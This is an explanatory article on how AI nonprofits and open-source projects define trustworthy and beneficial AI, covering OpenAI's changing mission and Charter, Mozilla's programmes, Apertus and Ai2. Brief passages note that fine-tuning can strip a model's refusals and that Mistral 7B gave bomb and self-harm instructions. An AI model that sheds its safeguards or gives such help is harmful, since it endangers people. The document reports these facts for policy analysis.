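# What "trustworthy" and "beneficial" AI mean in nonprofit and open-source development

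## The two phrases, the organisations that use them, and the basic terms

Alongside ordinary companies, the organisations that build artificial intelligence, or write the rules for sharing it, include charities, a consortium of Swiss public institutions, and ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, a company controlled by a nonprofit. These organisations tend to say they want AI either to be trustworthy or to benefit humanity. Neither phrase has a single agreed meaning, so each organisation has had to decide for itself what the phrase requires. Some publish everything they make, while others rely on a board with legal power over a business.

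### Where the phrases come from

"Trustworthy AI" got its best-known definition from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that the European Commission appointed in 2018. The group presented the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) on 8 April 2019, after more than 500 comments came in on a draft. By its definition, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust, where "robust" covers both the technology and the social setting in which people use it. Seven requirements fill this out:

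- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and a human stays in a position to supervise the system.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, and there is a fallback plan in case something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: the developer protects personal data, looks after its quality and controls access to it.
- Transparency: the developer can trace and explain the system's decisions, and people know that they are dealing with an AI and what its limits are.
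- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the developer avoids unfair bias, makes the system accessible to people with disabilities and involves those it affects.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits all human beings, including future generations, and is environmentally sustainable.
- Accountability: someone answers for the results, auditors can examine the algorithms, data and design, and people can obtain redress.

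The list mixes properties of the machine, such as accuracy, which an engineer can measure, with properties of the institutions around it, such as redress, which needs somebody to hear complaints. In July 2020, after a trial period, the group turned the requirements into a checklist for developers and for organisations that use AI. They fill it in themselves, so a completed checklist is rather weak evidence for outsiders. Mozilla, the nonprofit group behind the Firefox browser, took the term from the European experts but set its own shorter test: accountability, agency, and individual and collective well-being.

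The other phrase goes back to 11 December 2015, when OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit research company that aimed to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". The founders argued that because a nonprofit had no need to earn a financial return, its researchers could concentrate on doing good and the organisation could "build value for everyone rather than shareholders". They encouraged staff to publish their work and promised to share any patents with the world. Donors committed $1 billion. About $137 million arrived in the first four years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025).

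Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the text of that announcement the same day for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on risks from technology. In that copy, the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The sentence on OpenAI's own page now ends at "as possible", without the word "safely", which gave the founders an explicit reason to hold a model back.

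Trustworthiness is a property of a particular system and the people who run it, and an outsider with enough access can check much of it before release. Benefit to humanity is a claim about consequences for everybody, including people who will never use the system, and nobody can verify it in advance. The two overlap, since the European list includes a requirement that AI benefit all human beings. But a well-audited system could still do very little good, and outsiders might be unable to audit a very useful one.

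### Seven organisations

An organisation's legal form determines who may take money out of it and strongly influences who can hold its leaders to their stated purpose.

| Type | Organisation | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| Charity that builds models | Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) | US charity |
| Charity that builds models | EleutherAI | US charity |
| Charity that owns or controls companies | Mozilla | Two linked US charities, one of which owns the companies |
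| Charity that owns or controls companies | OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation in control of a public benefit corporation |
| Public consortium | Apertus | Joint project of Swiss public institutions |
| Standards body | Open Source Initiative | US charity |
| Hosting body | Linux Foundation | US trade association |

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded Ai2 in Seattle in 2014. Ai2's *About us* describes work on open models, data, robotics and conservation. The institute had about 200 staff when its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026 to pursue research at the largest scale. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Peter Clark, a founding member, became interim chief executive. In an interview Ai2 (2026) published in May, Clark argued that a nonprofit can spend time on problems that need sustained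 attention and have no short-term benefit.

EleutherAI is much smaller, with 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers. It began in July 2020 as an online chat group for people who wanted to openly replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 model, and it became a nonprofit institute in early 2023.

Since June 2026, a new charity, Mozilla.org, has owned the Mozilla group's trademarks and companies, including the maker of Firefox and an AI business, Mozilla.ai. The Mozilla Foundation makes grants and, according to Mozilla, appoints most of the new charity's board. Mozilla's *The web is evolving. So are we* likens Mozilla.org to an endowment that allocates money across the group and manages its brands. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation has controlled a public benefit corporation since October 2025, as its chair, Taylor (2025), announced in *Built to benefit everyone*.

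Apertus is a language model rather than an organisation. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, build it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). CSCS (2026) announced the current version, Apertus 1.5, on 24 July 2026. The model is part of a wider programme, the Swiss AI Initiative, and the two universities have equal voting power on its steering committee. The governing body of the federal universities has contributed 20 million Swiss francs, according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*. Industry partners and donors also contribute, and there are no shareholders.

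The remaining two organisations are relevant because their work affects models and software that other people build. The Open Source Initiative maintains the definitions of open-source software and open-source AI. The Linux Foundation hosts software projects that many companies share.

### What the law forbids and permits

A nonprofit may charge for its services, run a surplus and pay salaries, but it may not pay the surplus out to owners. In the United States, a charity is an organisation that qualifies under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. The tax authority, the IRS, requires it to operate exclusively for purposes listed in the statute, such as science and education, and forbids any of its earnings from going to a private shareholder or individual. According to the IRS's *Inurement/private benefit* guidance, a charity may not operate for the benefit of its creator, the creator's family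 or anyone they control. If an influential insider extracts an excessive benefit, the IRS can tax both the insider and the managers who agreed to it. Charities may lobby only within limits and may not take part in election campaigns.

In exchange, donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. But a charity has no shares to sell, which in AI means forgoing a large source of funding. Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that a prominent venture capitalist offered to raise $100 million for the lab, over 30 times its annual budget, if it gave up its charitable status. She declined, but foundations still ask how they can know that EleutherAI will not "pull an OpenAI".

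A trade association is also a nonprofit and is under the same ban on paying out earnings. The IRS's *Exemption requirements* for a "business league", the category that includes trade associations, require the organisation to work to improve conditions in one or more lines of business and to have meaningful support from members. As a trade association, the Linux Foundation is answerable to an industry's common interest in a way that Ai2 is not. Donors to a trade association do not get the charitable deduction, which the IRS counts among the benefits particular to 501(c)(3) organisations.

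A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company. It has shareholders and can pay them dividends. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the law of the state where many large US companies incorporate, its directors must balance three things:

- the shareholders' financial interests;
- the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- one or more specific public benefits that the company names in its founding certificate.

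Enforcement is limited. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to shareholders, unless its own rules require more. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. The people the benefit is supposed to help have no legal claim against the directors.

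Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013, and its courts first ruled on the duties of PBC directors on 29 July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the case. A PBC that needed capital borrowed from two existing investors on terms that would raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued the directors who negotiated the deal, and lost. Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. The judge held that PBC directors cannot pursue that alone, because they must balance shareholders' financial interests with other interests. The judge also applied a statutory protection that upholds a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in it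 and did not do something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

This corporate form lets directors put a mission ahead of profit, but it probably gives them about as much freedom not to. The shareholders in this case complained mainly about money. No court has yet heard shareholders claim that a board neglected the public benefit, though directors would have the same protection against that claim.

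The Open Source Initiative calls itself a "California public benefit corporation", which is easily confused with the Delaware form but is close to its opposite. Its *Articles of Incorporation* (2007) make it a nonprofit "not organized for the private gain of any person". It is a charity and has no shareholders whose interests it must balance against other aims.

### Weights, fine-tuning and degrees of openness

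A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers adjusted during training. The developer's computers give the model a stretch of text, compare its prediction of the next word with the word that actually follows, and change the weights slightly to improve the prediction. They repeat this across an enormous quantity of text. The final weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and a powerful enough computer can run the model without asking the developer.

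They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of new examples. Researchers at EPFL, for instance, used Apertus as one of the starting points for MeditronFO, a framework for building medical language models. Fine-tuning costs far less than training from scratch, and it can change a model's behaviour as well as its knowledge. If a developer has trained a model to refuse dangerous requests, someone else may be able to remove the refusals by fine-tuning it. EleutherAI has a research programme on safeguards that still work after fine-tuning.

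How much outsiders can do with a model depends on how much the developer releases. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and people send requests over the internet. Outsiders see the inputs and outputs, and the developer can change the model or switch it off at any time. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them privately, study the model's inner workings and fine-tune it. The developer may still withhold the training data and the training code.

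A fully open model also comes with that material, including intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Apertus is one example. Another is Olmicro, a set of five small models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, which Ai2 released on 30 November 2026 with the code, logs and checkpoints from their training. With checkpoints, a researcher can watch an ability emerge or try a different training recipe from an earlier point. Ai2 credits its open releases with helping independent researchers find unintended behaviour, gaps in medical knowledge and reuse of human-written text. Ai2 is not a neutral judge of this, but its point about reused text is easy to accept because researchers need the training text to trace a passage back to its source.

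People often call all downloadable models "open source", which blurs these differences. The short definition that appears alongside the Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) reserves the label for systems whose terms let anyone use, study, modify and share them. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data that the Initiative's full definition requires.

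### Inspection by anyone, recall by no one

Openness supports some of the qualities that the two phrases describe and hinders others. The Swiss canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents in-house, without relying on a commercial provider. It can do this because it has the model's weights, and anyone can examine both the weights and the training data. Judged by the European list, Apertus therefore does well on transparency and accountability.

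But suppose the Swiss team discovered that its model garbles drug doses in Italian, or gives substantial help to a poisoner. The developer of a closed model could correct or withdraw it for every user at once. The Swiss team could publish a corrected version and urge people to install it, but it could not change the copies already on other people's computers, and the poisoner would still have the old version. The European experts asked for a fallback plan in case something goes wrong, and a developer who has published the weights can no longer use the most obvious one, which is to correct or withdraw the model for everyone.

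## What the mission statements say and what they commit their authors to

Organisations that want to make AI trustworthy or beneficial usually state that aim in a mission statement. For a US charity, the wording can have legal force. The software developer Willison (2026) notes in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* that most charities must describe their mission on an annual tax return, and that the IRS can use the description to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption.

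Readers can better judge how much a mission statement commits its authors to by asking what they intend to build or ensure, for whom, under what limits, and how anyone would know if they had failed.

### Four missions

OpenAI's mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Its 2018 Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Ai2's mission is "Building breakthrough AI to solve the world's biggest problems".

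EleutherAI aims to advance research on the interpretability and alignment of open-source models, to make sure that people outside a handful of companies can study large models, and to educate the public about what these models can do and what risks they pose. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model, and alignment researchers try to make a model do what people intend.

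LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit led by Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, aims to make the most capable AI systems "safe by design". Its main project, Scientist AI, is meant to make predictions people can inspect and to have no hidden goals or preferences.

| Organisation | What it will build or ensure | For whom | Limits it accepts | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | That AGI is beneficial, whoever builds it | All of humanity | None in the mission itself; some in the Charter | Nothing stated, and AGI would have to exist first |
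| Ai2 | "Breakthrough AI" that solves large problems | The world | None in the mission; its core values include sharing everything it makes | Nothing stated for the mission; withholding a model or dataset would go against its values |
| EleutherAI | Research on open models, wide access for those who study models, public education | Independent researchers and the public | None on its own conduct | Only a handful of companies can study large models |
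| LawZero | Safe-by-design systems, starting with Scientist AI | Humanity | No hidden goals in the system; nonprofit status to keep out market pressure | Scientist AI has hidden goals, or auditors cannot follow its predictions |

OpenAI's mission statement makes the strongest promise and is the hardest to check. "Ensure" is a strong word for an outcome that also depends on governments, competitors and customers. "All of humanity" is even stronger, because read literally it means that AGI would be a failure if it left one person worse off. Presumably nobody at OpenAI intends that, but the mission sets no other threshold, so a critic and a director can each choose a different one.

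Ai2 doesn't name the problems it hopes to solve, but its other statements are easier to hold it to. In October, Ai2 (2026) described its "wider mission" as building research artifacts that anyone can study and extend, and developing tools for science together with scientists. Outsiders can try studying and extending the artifacts themselves, and Google has recreated the training run of one Ai2 model, Olmo 3 7B, on its own chips. That is good evidence that people can study and extend Ai2's work, but very little evidence about whether any of the world's biggest problems got smaller.

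EleutherAI's aims mostly concern who gets to study AI, and less what AI does to the world, which makes them fairly easy to check. On a strict reading, EleutherAI is already falling short on access, because outsiders cannot examine the inner workings of a closed model. EleutherAI's research page adds the more practical aim of making AI systems "legible, reproducible, and safer" by releasing what other researchers need.

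LawZero says that its Scientist AI "operates without hidden goals or preferences". This is an engineering claim, which experts could in principle refute, but it's hard to show that a system has no hidden goals. The claim is also in the present tense, though LawZero is still developing the system. LawZero earlier described the AI it aims to build as "non-agentic", meaning that it doesn't act in the world to pursue goals, and said that it could supervise systems that do. LawZero also says that its nonprofit status insulates it from market pressure to deploy quickly. The up to $300 million that Canada and Germany have jointly committed should help with this, though the chipmaker Nvidia is also a supporter.

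None of the four missions includes a general test like Mozilla's test of accountability, agency and well-being. The narrower missions are easier to check, but they leave out most of what people want to know when they ask whether AI is beneficial.

### OpenAI's tax returns, 2016 to 2024

Anyone can trace changes in OpenAI's mission statement because the IRS makes charities' returns public. Willison extracted the statement from nine years of returns and loaded the text into software that programmers use to track edits, so every change is visible.

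| Tax year | Main change to the mission text | "Safely"? | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, 2017 | Original text, with a pledge to share openly | No | Yes |
| 2018, 2019 | The sharing pledge goes | No | Yes |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" | No | Yes |
| 2021 | OpenAI will "build" AI itself | No | Yes |
| 2022, 2023 | AI now "safely benefits humanity" | Yes | Yes |
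| 2024 | One sentence replaces the whole text | No | No |

In the first return, which the data site Siviq reproduces, OpenAI wrote that it was trying to build AI "as part of a larger community" and wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". It had already told the IRS in its 2016 application for tax exemption that regularly sharing its research with the public was "central to the mission", according to a report carried by The Himalayan Times.

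The pledge no longer appeared two returns later. OpenAI signed its 2018 return in November 2019, eight months after announcing a for-profit arm. Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* shows that the same return lists the release of the Charter among the year's achievements. OpenAI was therefore using a long version of its mission for the IRS and a short one for the public at the same time.

OpenAI's 2021 edits were larger than they look. Its goal changed from helping "the world build safe AI technology" to developing and deploying that technology itself. It had also described its approach as the one "most likely to benefit" humanity, but now stated without qualification that the AI it would build "benefits" humanity. It added the word "safely" a year later.

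The 2024 return reduced all this to the sentence about AGI and all of humanity. "Safely" was in only two of the eight earlier returns, those for 2022 and 2023, though Gioino (2026), reporting the change for Fortune in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that it had been in every previous filing. The word is missing, for example, from the mission text in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 and from the 2016 and 2018 texts. A partial copy of the 2021 return at Intellispect has general-purpose AI "that benefits" humanity, without "safely". The list of texts at the end of Gioino's article also shows the word only in the 2022 and 2023 returns. That list contains six versions of the mission, which makes five changes, not six as in the headline.

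The claim is true in a weaker form, because the 2024 return was the first in which OpenAI left safety out of its mission altogether. All eight earlier returns included the phrase "safe AI technology".

### Did OpenAI demote safety?

The main criticism comes from Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who studies nonprofit accountability. He argues in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* that the deletions explicitly signal that OpenAI now ranks its profits above the safety of its products. The timing is consistent with his argument, since OpenAI signed the tax return on 17 November 2025, three weeks after its agreement with California's attorney general that let it restructure, and dropped the promise about financial return in the same edit. He also cites a report that OpenAI had disbanded its "mission alignment" team, and lawsuits that accuse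 the company of psychological manipulation and wrongful death.

However, OpenAI had already used the sentence in the Charter seven years earlier, followed immediately by a promise to attempt to build "safe and beneficial AGI". OpenAI (2019) repeated it when announcing the for-profit arm in March 2019, adding that it would pursue the mission "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". The sentence was also in the charity's Articles of Incorporation before OpenAI changed its tax form. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign against the restructuring, quoted it from the Articles, along with a ban on working for "the private gain of any person". The campaigners relied on the short sentence as a protection worth defending, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it announced a turn towards shareholders.

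OpenAI still writes about safety elsewhere. Later in the 2024 return, it says it set up its Safety and Security Committee because it recognised the importance of AI "that safely benefits humanity", the phrase it had removed from the mission line. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* states the mission alongside a demand that powerful systems remain safe and under human control.

OpenAI says it "rephrased" the mission. In the passage that Gioino quotes, the company cites the 2019 wording and writes that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". It doesn't explain why it left the older text on its tax form for another six years. Taylor and Altman, OpenAI's chair and chief executive, said while planning the new structure that the mission "remains the same". The Associated Press (AP) article *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports that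 a spokesperson had earlier told AP the mission has remained constant. That is true only of the general aim of benefiting humanity. By the 2018 return, the text no longer included an activity that OpenAI had called central to the mission in 2016.

On balance, the deletion is weak evidence about OpenAI's priorities, because the phrase about financial return stayed on the form for years after OpenAI had begun raising money from investors. In its filing for 2020, OpenAI described itself as unconstrained by a need for financial return and, one page later, credited its research to a "capped-profit company" (one that limits what investors can earn) that it controlled in order to "rapidly scale investments". The phrase was still in the filing for 2023. Since the words stayed while the practice changed, their removal isn't much evidence about practice either. It probably made the form more accurate.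 OpenAI's release decisions would be better evidence of whether it trades safety for profit.

Ebrahim's other, better argument is that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if the mission doesn't mention it. OpenAI agreed in a 2025 memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General, *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG*, that the company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. A defender of the mission's wording can answer that it already implies safety, since a catastrophe would benefit nobody. This answer works less well for a product that helps hundreds of millions of people and seriously harms a few thousand, because a director could sincerely conclude that the product benefits humanity overall.

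### The promises in the Charter

The Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, contains most of the detail that the mission lacks. Its four headings are broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation.

On benefits, OpenAI commits to use any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for the good of all, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". How much the limit on concentrating power rules out depends on how "unduly" is read. OpenAI also writes that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a director's legal duty to act for the organisation and its purpose, not for private gain. It is normally enforceable because somebody can sue over a breach, which humanity cannot do. OpenAI makes a more practical promise to act diligently to minimise conflicts of interest among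 employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. An auditor with access to contracts and shareholdings could check whether it had kept this promise, though OpenAI could always reply that it had reduced the conflicts as far as its need for money allowed.

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to do the research that would make AGI safe and to encourage other developers to adopt it. The Charter sets no minimum for this work, so although an outsider could count the papers or staff, only a complete halt would clearly break the promise.

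The Charter's section on cooperation commits OpenAI to work with other research and policy institutions and to provide public goods that help society prepare for AGI. In 2018 these goods included "publishing most of our AI research", which anyone could have checked. But the same sentence predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce OpenAI's publishing, so becoming less open later did not break the Charter.

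The most specific commitment concerns competition. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would depend on case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

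This is a remarkable commitment for a developer to put in writing, and unlike most of the Charter it includes a number and a deadline. If the conditions were plainly met and OpenAI carried on as before, everyone could see that it had broken its word. But the conditions are open to dispute, and the Charter gives the trigger only as an example of what they might be. Suppose a rival laboratory announced that it expected to build AGI within eighteen months. OpenAI could answer that the real odds were below one half, that the rival was careless about safety, or that OpenAI would get there first. The Charter doesn't appoint any outside person or body to settle these points.

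The promise to stop is also in tension with OpenAI's pursuit of technical leadership. OpenAI argues in the Charter that advocating for safety and good policy would not be enough, so it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". The better it succeeds, the less likely it is that another project will get close to AGI first. If two laboratories were level, each could believe it was ahead and neither would have to stop, which is the kind of race the promise was supposed to prevent. The promise would do most good if OpenAI had clearly fallen behind a rival it trusted, but that is also when OpenAI would lose least by stopping.

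### The five principles of 2026

OpenAI published a second set of principles on 26 April 2026. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps the mission sentence and lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability.

Some of this continues the Charter. The worry about concentrated power has grown and is now the first principle. Altman wants democratic processes to shape the key decisions about AI, so that laboratories don't make them alone. Much of the rest is about access. Under empowerment, OpenAI will give users as much freedom as it reasonably can, but it will err on the side of caution when it is uncertain and relax constraints as evidence comes in. Under universal prosperity, Altman explains why OpenAI buys enormous amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small.

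The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* treats the list partly as a justification for such business decisions. It also observes that Altman contrasts control by a few companies with power in the hands of the people, without mentioning a third possibility, many competing providers. This lets OpenAI present itself as spreading power while remaining a central supplier. The criticism seems fair, since a company that provides a billion people with a very useful tool can still change the terms.

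The promise to stop and assist is absent. Altman instead expects that OpenAI will at times have to work with governments, international bodies and other AGI developers until serious problems are "sufficiently solved", and only then proceed further. This is broader than the old promise in that it covers societal problems as well as technical ones and could apply when OpenAI is in the lead. But it is a much weaker commitment because it is a forecast. It has no trigger and no promise to stop competing, and OpenAI would decide for itself what counts as "sufficiently solved". The Charter's language about a fiduciary duty to humanity and about conflicts of interest is also missing.

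Altman does make one promise that outsiders can test, which is to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". The same post did poorly by that standard, since Altman doesn't mention the Charter or say whether the promise to assist a rival still holds. OpenAI left the Charter online, so a reader could reasonably conclude that both documents apply. But in its public policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) said that five core principles guide its work, and listed the new ones. The agenda was more concrete than the principles. In it, OpenAI backed state laws that emphasise enforceable accountability for developers and public reporting on catastrophic risks and safety incidents, although it also wanted a federal framework to replace state rules on the same risks.

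### What vagueness does

An organization with a vague mission can change almost any of its plans and still claim to be pursuing that mission. In its 2016 application, OpenAI told the IRS that it did not plan to play any role in developing commercial products. It now sells them on a large scale, and its spokesperson can call this the best way to accomplish the same mission because "benefits all of humanity" doesn't specify a method. This flexibility also has a legitimate use, since the founders could not have known in 2015 what AI would cost or how dangerous it might become. A permanent duty to publish everything could have forced them to release a model they thought unsafe.

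But a mission can leave room for change without being this broad. EleutherAI began by giving people access to large models when almost none were public. Once others were releasing them too, it moved towards studying how models learn and how to make open ones safer. Its stated aims cover both kinds of work and still describe what would count as failure.

A vague mission is harder to enforce. Before the October 2025 agreements, Not For Private Gain warned the attorneys general of California and Delaware that their authority to protect OpenAI's charitable mission extended only to the nonprofit's board. To win a case against the board, an attorney general would have to show that it had strayed from its purpose. The old pledge to share plans and capabilities and the phrase about financial return would each have given the attorney general something definite to compare with the board's conduct.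 "Safely" would have helped less, since OpenAI never defined it on the form, but the directors would at least have had to explain why they thought a product was safe. Under the present wording, they can defend a risky release by arguing that its benefits to humanity outweigh its harms.

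## How Mozilla turned "trustworthy AI" into programmes and products

Mozilla published the final version of its paper *Creating Trustworthy AI* in December 2020. Besides the test of accountability, agency and well-being, the paper's definition requires AI to be "demonstrably worthy of trust". "Demonstrably" means that a builder has to offer evidence, and popularity doesn't count as evidence because people trust plenty of products for bad reasons.

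Mozilla described the paper as "more like an action plan" than traditional research. It was already spending more than $20 million a year on what it calls movement building (research, advocacy and grants) and had decided to focus that money on trustworthy AI. The plan covers consumer technology, including social media, search engines, smart-home devices, and lending and hiring platforms. Mozilla mostly leaves police facial recognition and autonomous weapons to other groups, partly because it thinks new technologies often become normal in consumer products before governments adopt them.

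### The theory of change

A theory of change is a plan that works backwards from a goal to the conditions that would bring it about. The Mozilla Foundation's *Introduction to the Theory of Change* sets the goal that "consumer technology enriches the lives of human beings". Two principles follow from this goal, agency and accountability. Agency means that builders should plan for privacy, transparency and people's control over their own affairs when they design a system. If the system later discriminates, abuses data or makes people unsafe, accountability means that somebody has to answer for it.

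Mozilla lists well-being, the remaining part of its definition, as a consideration under agency rather than as a separate principle. This matters because the definition includes "collective" well-being, the part that most clearly covers people who never chose to use the system. The plan has no separate mechanism for protecting them.

Mozilla then names four medium-term outcomes: builders change their practice, trustworthy products reach early adopters, consumers demand such products, and governments use new and existing laws to push the industry in the same direction. It argues that all four must advance together, as similar changes did when Microsoft lost control of the web in the early 2000s. Regulators restrained Microsoft, open-source developers built Firefox, web developers adopted shared standards, and users switched. The analogy is weakest on consumers, because anyone could quickly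 compare two browsers, but a loan applicant cannot tell from the outside whether an algorithm was fair.

*Mozilla's Theory of Change*, published by the Mozilla Foundation, lists four signs of progress for each outcome. For example, consumers should be "increasingly willing and able" to choose critically, and regulators should have the data they need to scrutinise AI. None of the sixteen signs has a numerical target or a deadline, so it would be hard to show that the programme had failed by its own standard.

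### One action under each outcome

*Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI* (Surman, Bdeir and colleagues, 2024) is Mozilla's progress report on its work since 2020.

Mozilla wanted to change how builders work, so it paid universities to teach computing students about the social and political effects of their work. The Mozilla Foundation's *Executive Summary* of the 2020 paper mentions ethics courses at 17 US universities. By 2024, Mozilla's Responsible Computing Challenge had awarded $2.7 million to 33 institutions on three continents. Thousands of students took part, according to Surman and colleagues, but nobody has shown that this changed the products they went on to build.

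Mozilla expanded Common Voice, a public collection of speech recordings from volunteers that anyone can use to train voice software. It grew to more than 100 language datasets, including many local languages that large technology companies don't support. This is a solid result, but Common Voice is a resource for building products rather than a consumer product itself. Mozilla concedes in the progress report that there had been no wave of mainstream consumer products that gave people a real choice over how they deal with AI.

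The main consumer campaign was about YouTube's recommendation algorithm. Mozilla researchers used data from volunteers to study what the algorithm promoted, and in September 2023, after several years of pressure, YouTube announced that it would give civil society researchers access to important data. This is probably the best result of the four, because it let outsiders check a powerful system, though YouTube may have had other reasons, such as new European rules for large platforms. Some of the other victories Mozilla lists here have little to do with AI. Slack, a workplace chat service, added a way to block people, and the US carmakers' trade association called for a federal privacy law after Mozilla reported on the data that cars collect.

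In all of these cases, campaigners pressured companies. Under the theory, shoppers would also choose trustworthy products, but the progress report acknowledges that most casual users of generative AI were not thinking critically about whether to trust it.

Mozilla and its allies lobbied for the European Union's AI Act to require more transparency, set binding rules for the large models that other products build on, and impose duties of care along the supply chain. By February 2024, EU lawmakers had agreed in principle on a law with separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. So many groups lobbied over the Act that it is unclear how much credit Mozilla deserves.

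### From consumer protection to ownership

Open source was one tool among many in Mozilla's plan in 2020, but it became more central in March 2023, when Mozilla put $30 million into a new company, Mozilla.ai. Surman and Draief (2023), in *Mozilla wants to do for A.I. what it did for web browsers*, promised open-source tools that developers could build into their own products, beginning with a "trust layer" on top of large language models. One example was software that helps people notice when a model's output is made up. They also imagined personal AI that would deal with shops and government offices for its user. Each person would own their AI, but "trusted third parties" would run it.

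By the 2024 progress report, openness had become Mozilla's "guiding principle". Surman and colleagues argued that AI had become more closed and concentrated since 2020, as leading companies stopped publishing research and sold access to their models instead. If outsiders can inspect and alter a model, they can hold its maker to account, and smaller firms can offer people an alternative.

The same report acknowledges the limits of this argument, using the example of Mistral 7B, a model that the French company Mistral released in September 2023 without content filters. Researchers soon found that it would give instructions for making bombs and for self-harm. Mistral's founder replied that safety was the job of whoever built applications on the model. Surman and colleagues concluded that "openness alone will not lead to the creation of trustworthy models".

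By 2026 Mozilla was emphasising ownership more. It urged people to "Be owners, not renters" in July, when it announced its first report on the state of open-source AI. In the September edition, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, praised a Māori broadcaster's speech models, a crop-disease detector that works offline on East African farmers' phones, and the Swiss national model. Krikorian wrote, "They own it, and that is the whole idea". The plan's focus had also shifted from consumers of other companies' products in 2020 to mostly developers, businesses and governments that could run a model themselves.

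The clearest example is a project that Mozilla announced on 17 September 2026 with Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal. Mozilla wants to "make owning your AI as easy as renting it". The project has two halves:

- An open standard, which specifies how each piece of software connects to the next, so that an organisation can replace one part without rebuilding the rest.
- A reference implementation, which is a working version that an organisation can install on its own machines and connect to its own data. It comes with controls over who may see and do what.

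A small manufacturer, for instance, could use an assistant to search its manuals and old project files and draft reports, without sending any of them to an outside company. Mila leads the technical work. Mozilla is investing an initial $5 million, and Hypertec, a Montréal computing company, is adding $1 million to get the system running on its hardware. BetaKit's *Mila and Mozilla announce plans to build open-source AI for businesses* gives these amounts in Canadian dollars. The Canadian government has also announced its support. The partners have spent six months designing the architecture and testing that the parts work together. They expect to publish working standards by about March 2027, and there is little to evaluate before then.

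In Firefox, Mozilla emphasises choice. A day before the Mila announcement, it said it would add Mistral Small 4 to the models available in Smart Window, a browser AI assistant still in testing. It presented the deal as a way to stop a few companies from controlling the browser, the search engine and the model together. Mistral Small 4 is much newer than the model in the 2024 warning and may well behave better. But Mozilla said it chose the model for its performance, including in several languages, and did not mention safety tests.

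### What 1,494 developers can tell us

Mozilla's case for the Mila project relies partly on a survey it ran with the research firm SlashData in May 2026. The survey covered 1,494 developers worldwide who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* gives the main results.

| | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who use them (of 1,494) | 79% | 71% |
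| Users who have them in a pilot | 60% | 65% |
| Users who have them in production | 51% | 63% |
| Production rate by company size (954 professional developers) | 53% to 57% | 54% to 73% |

Half of the developers use both open and closed models, 29% use only open models and 21% use only closed ones. The production rates count only the users of each kind, so multiplying them by the share of developers who use that kind gives about 40% of all the developers with an open model in production and about 45% with a closed one. The headline figure of 79% using open models therefore makes their position look slightly stronger than it is.

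The survey is decent evidence of how common open models are among people who already build with AI, but not among organisations in general. McKinsey's earlier survey, *Open source technology in the age of AI*, for which the Mozilla Foundation was also a partner, found that 63% of respondents' organisations used an open-source model. The two surveys count different things, so the higher number in 2026 does not show growth. Mozilla also warns that its samples for Oceania (39 people) and Eastern Europe (98) are too small to be reliable.

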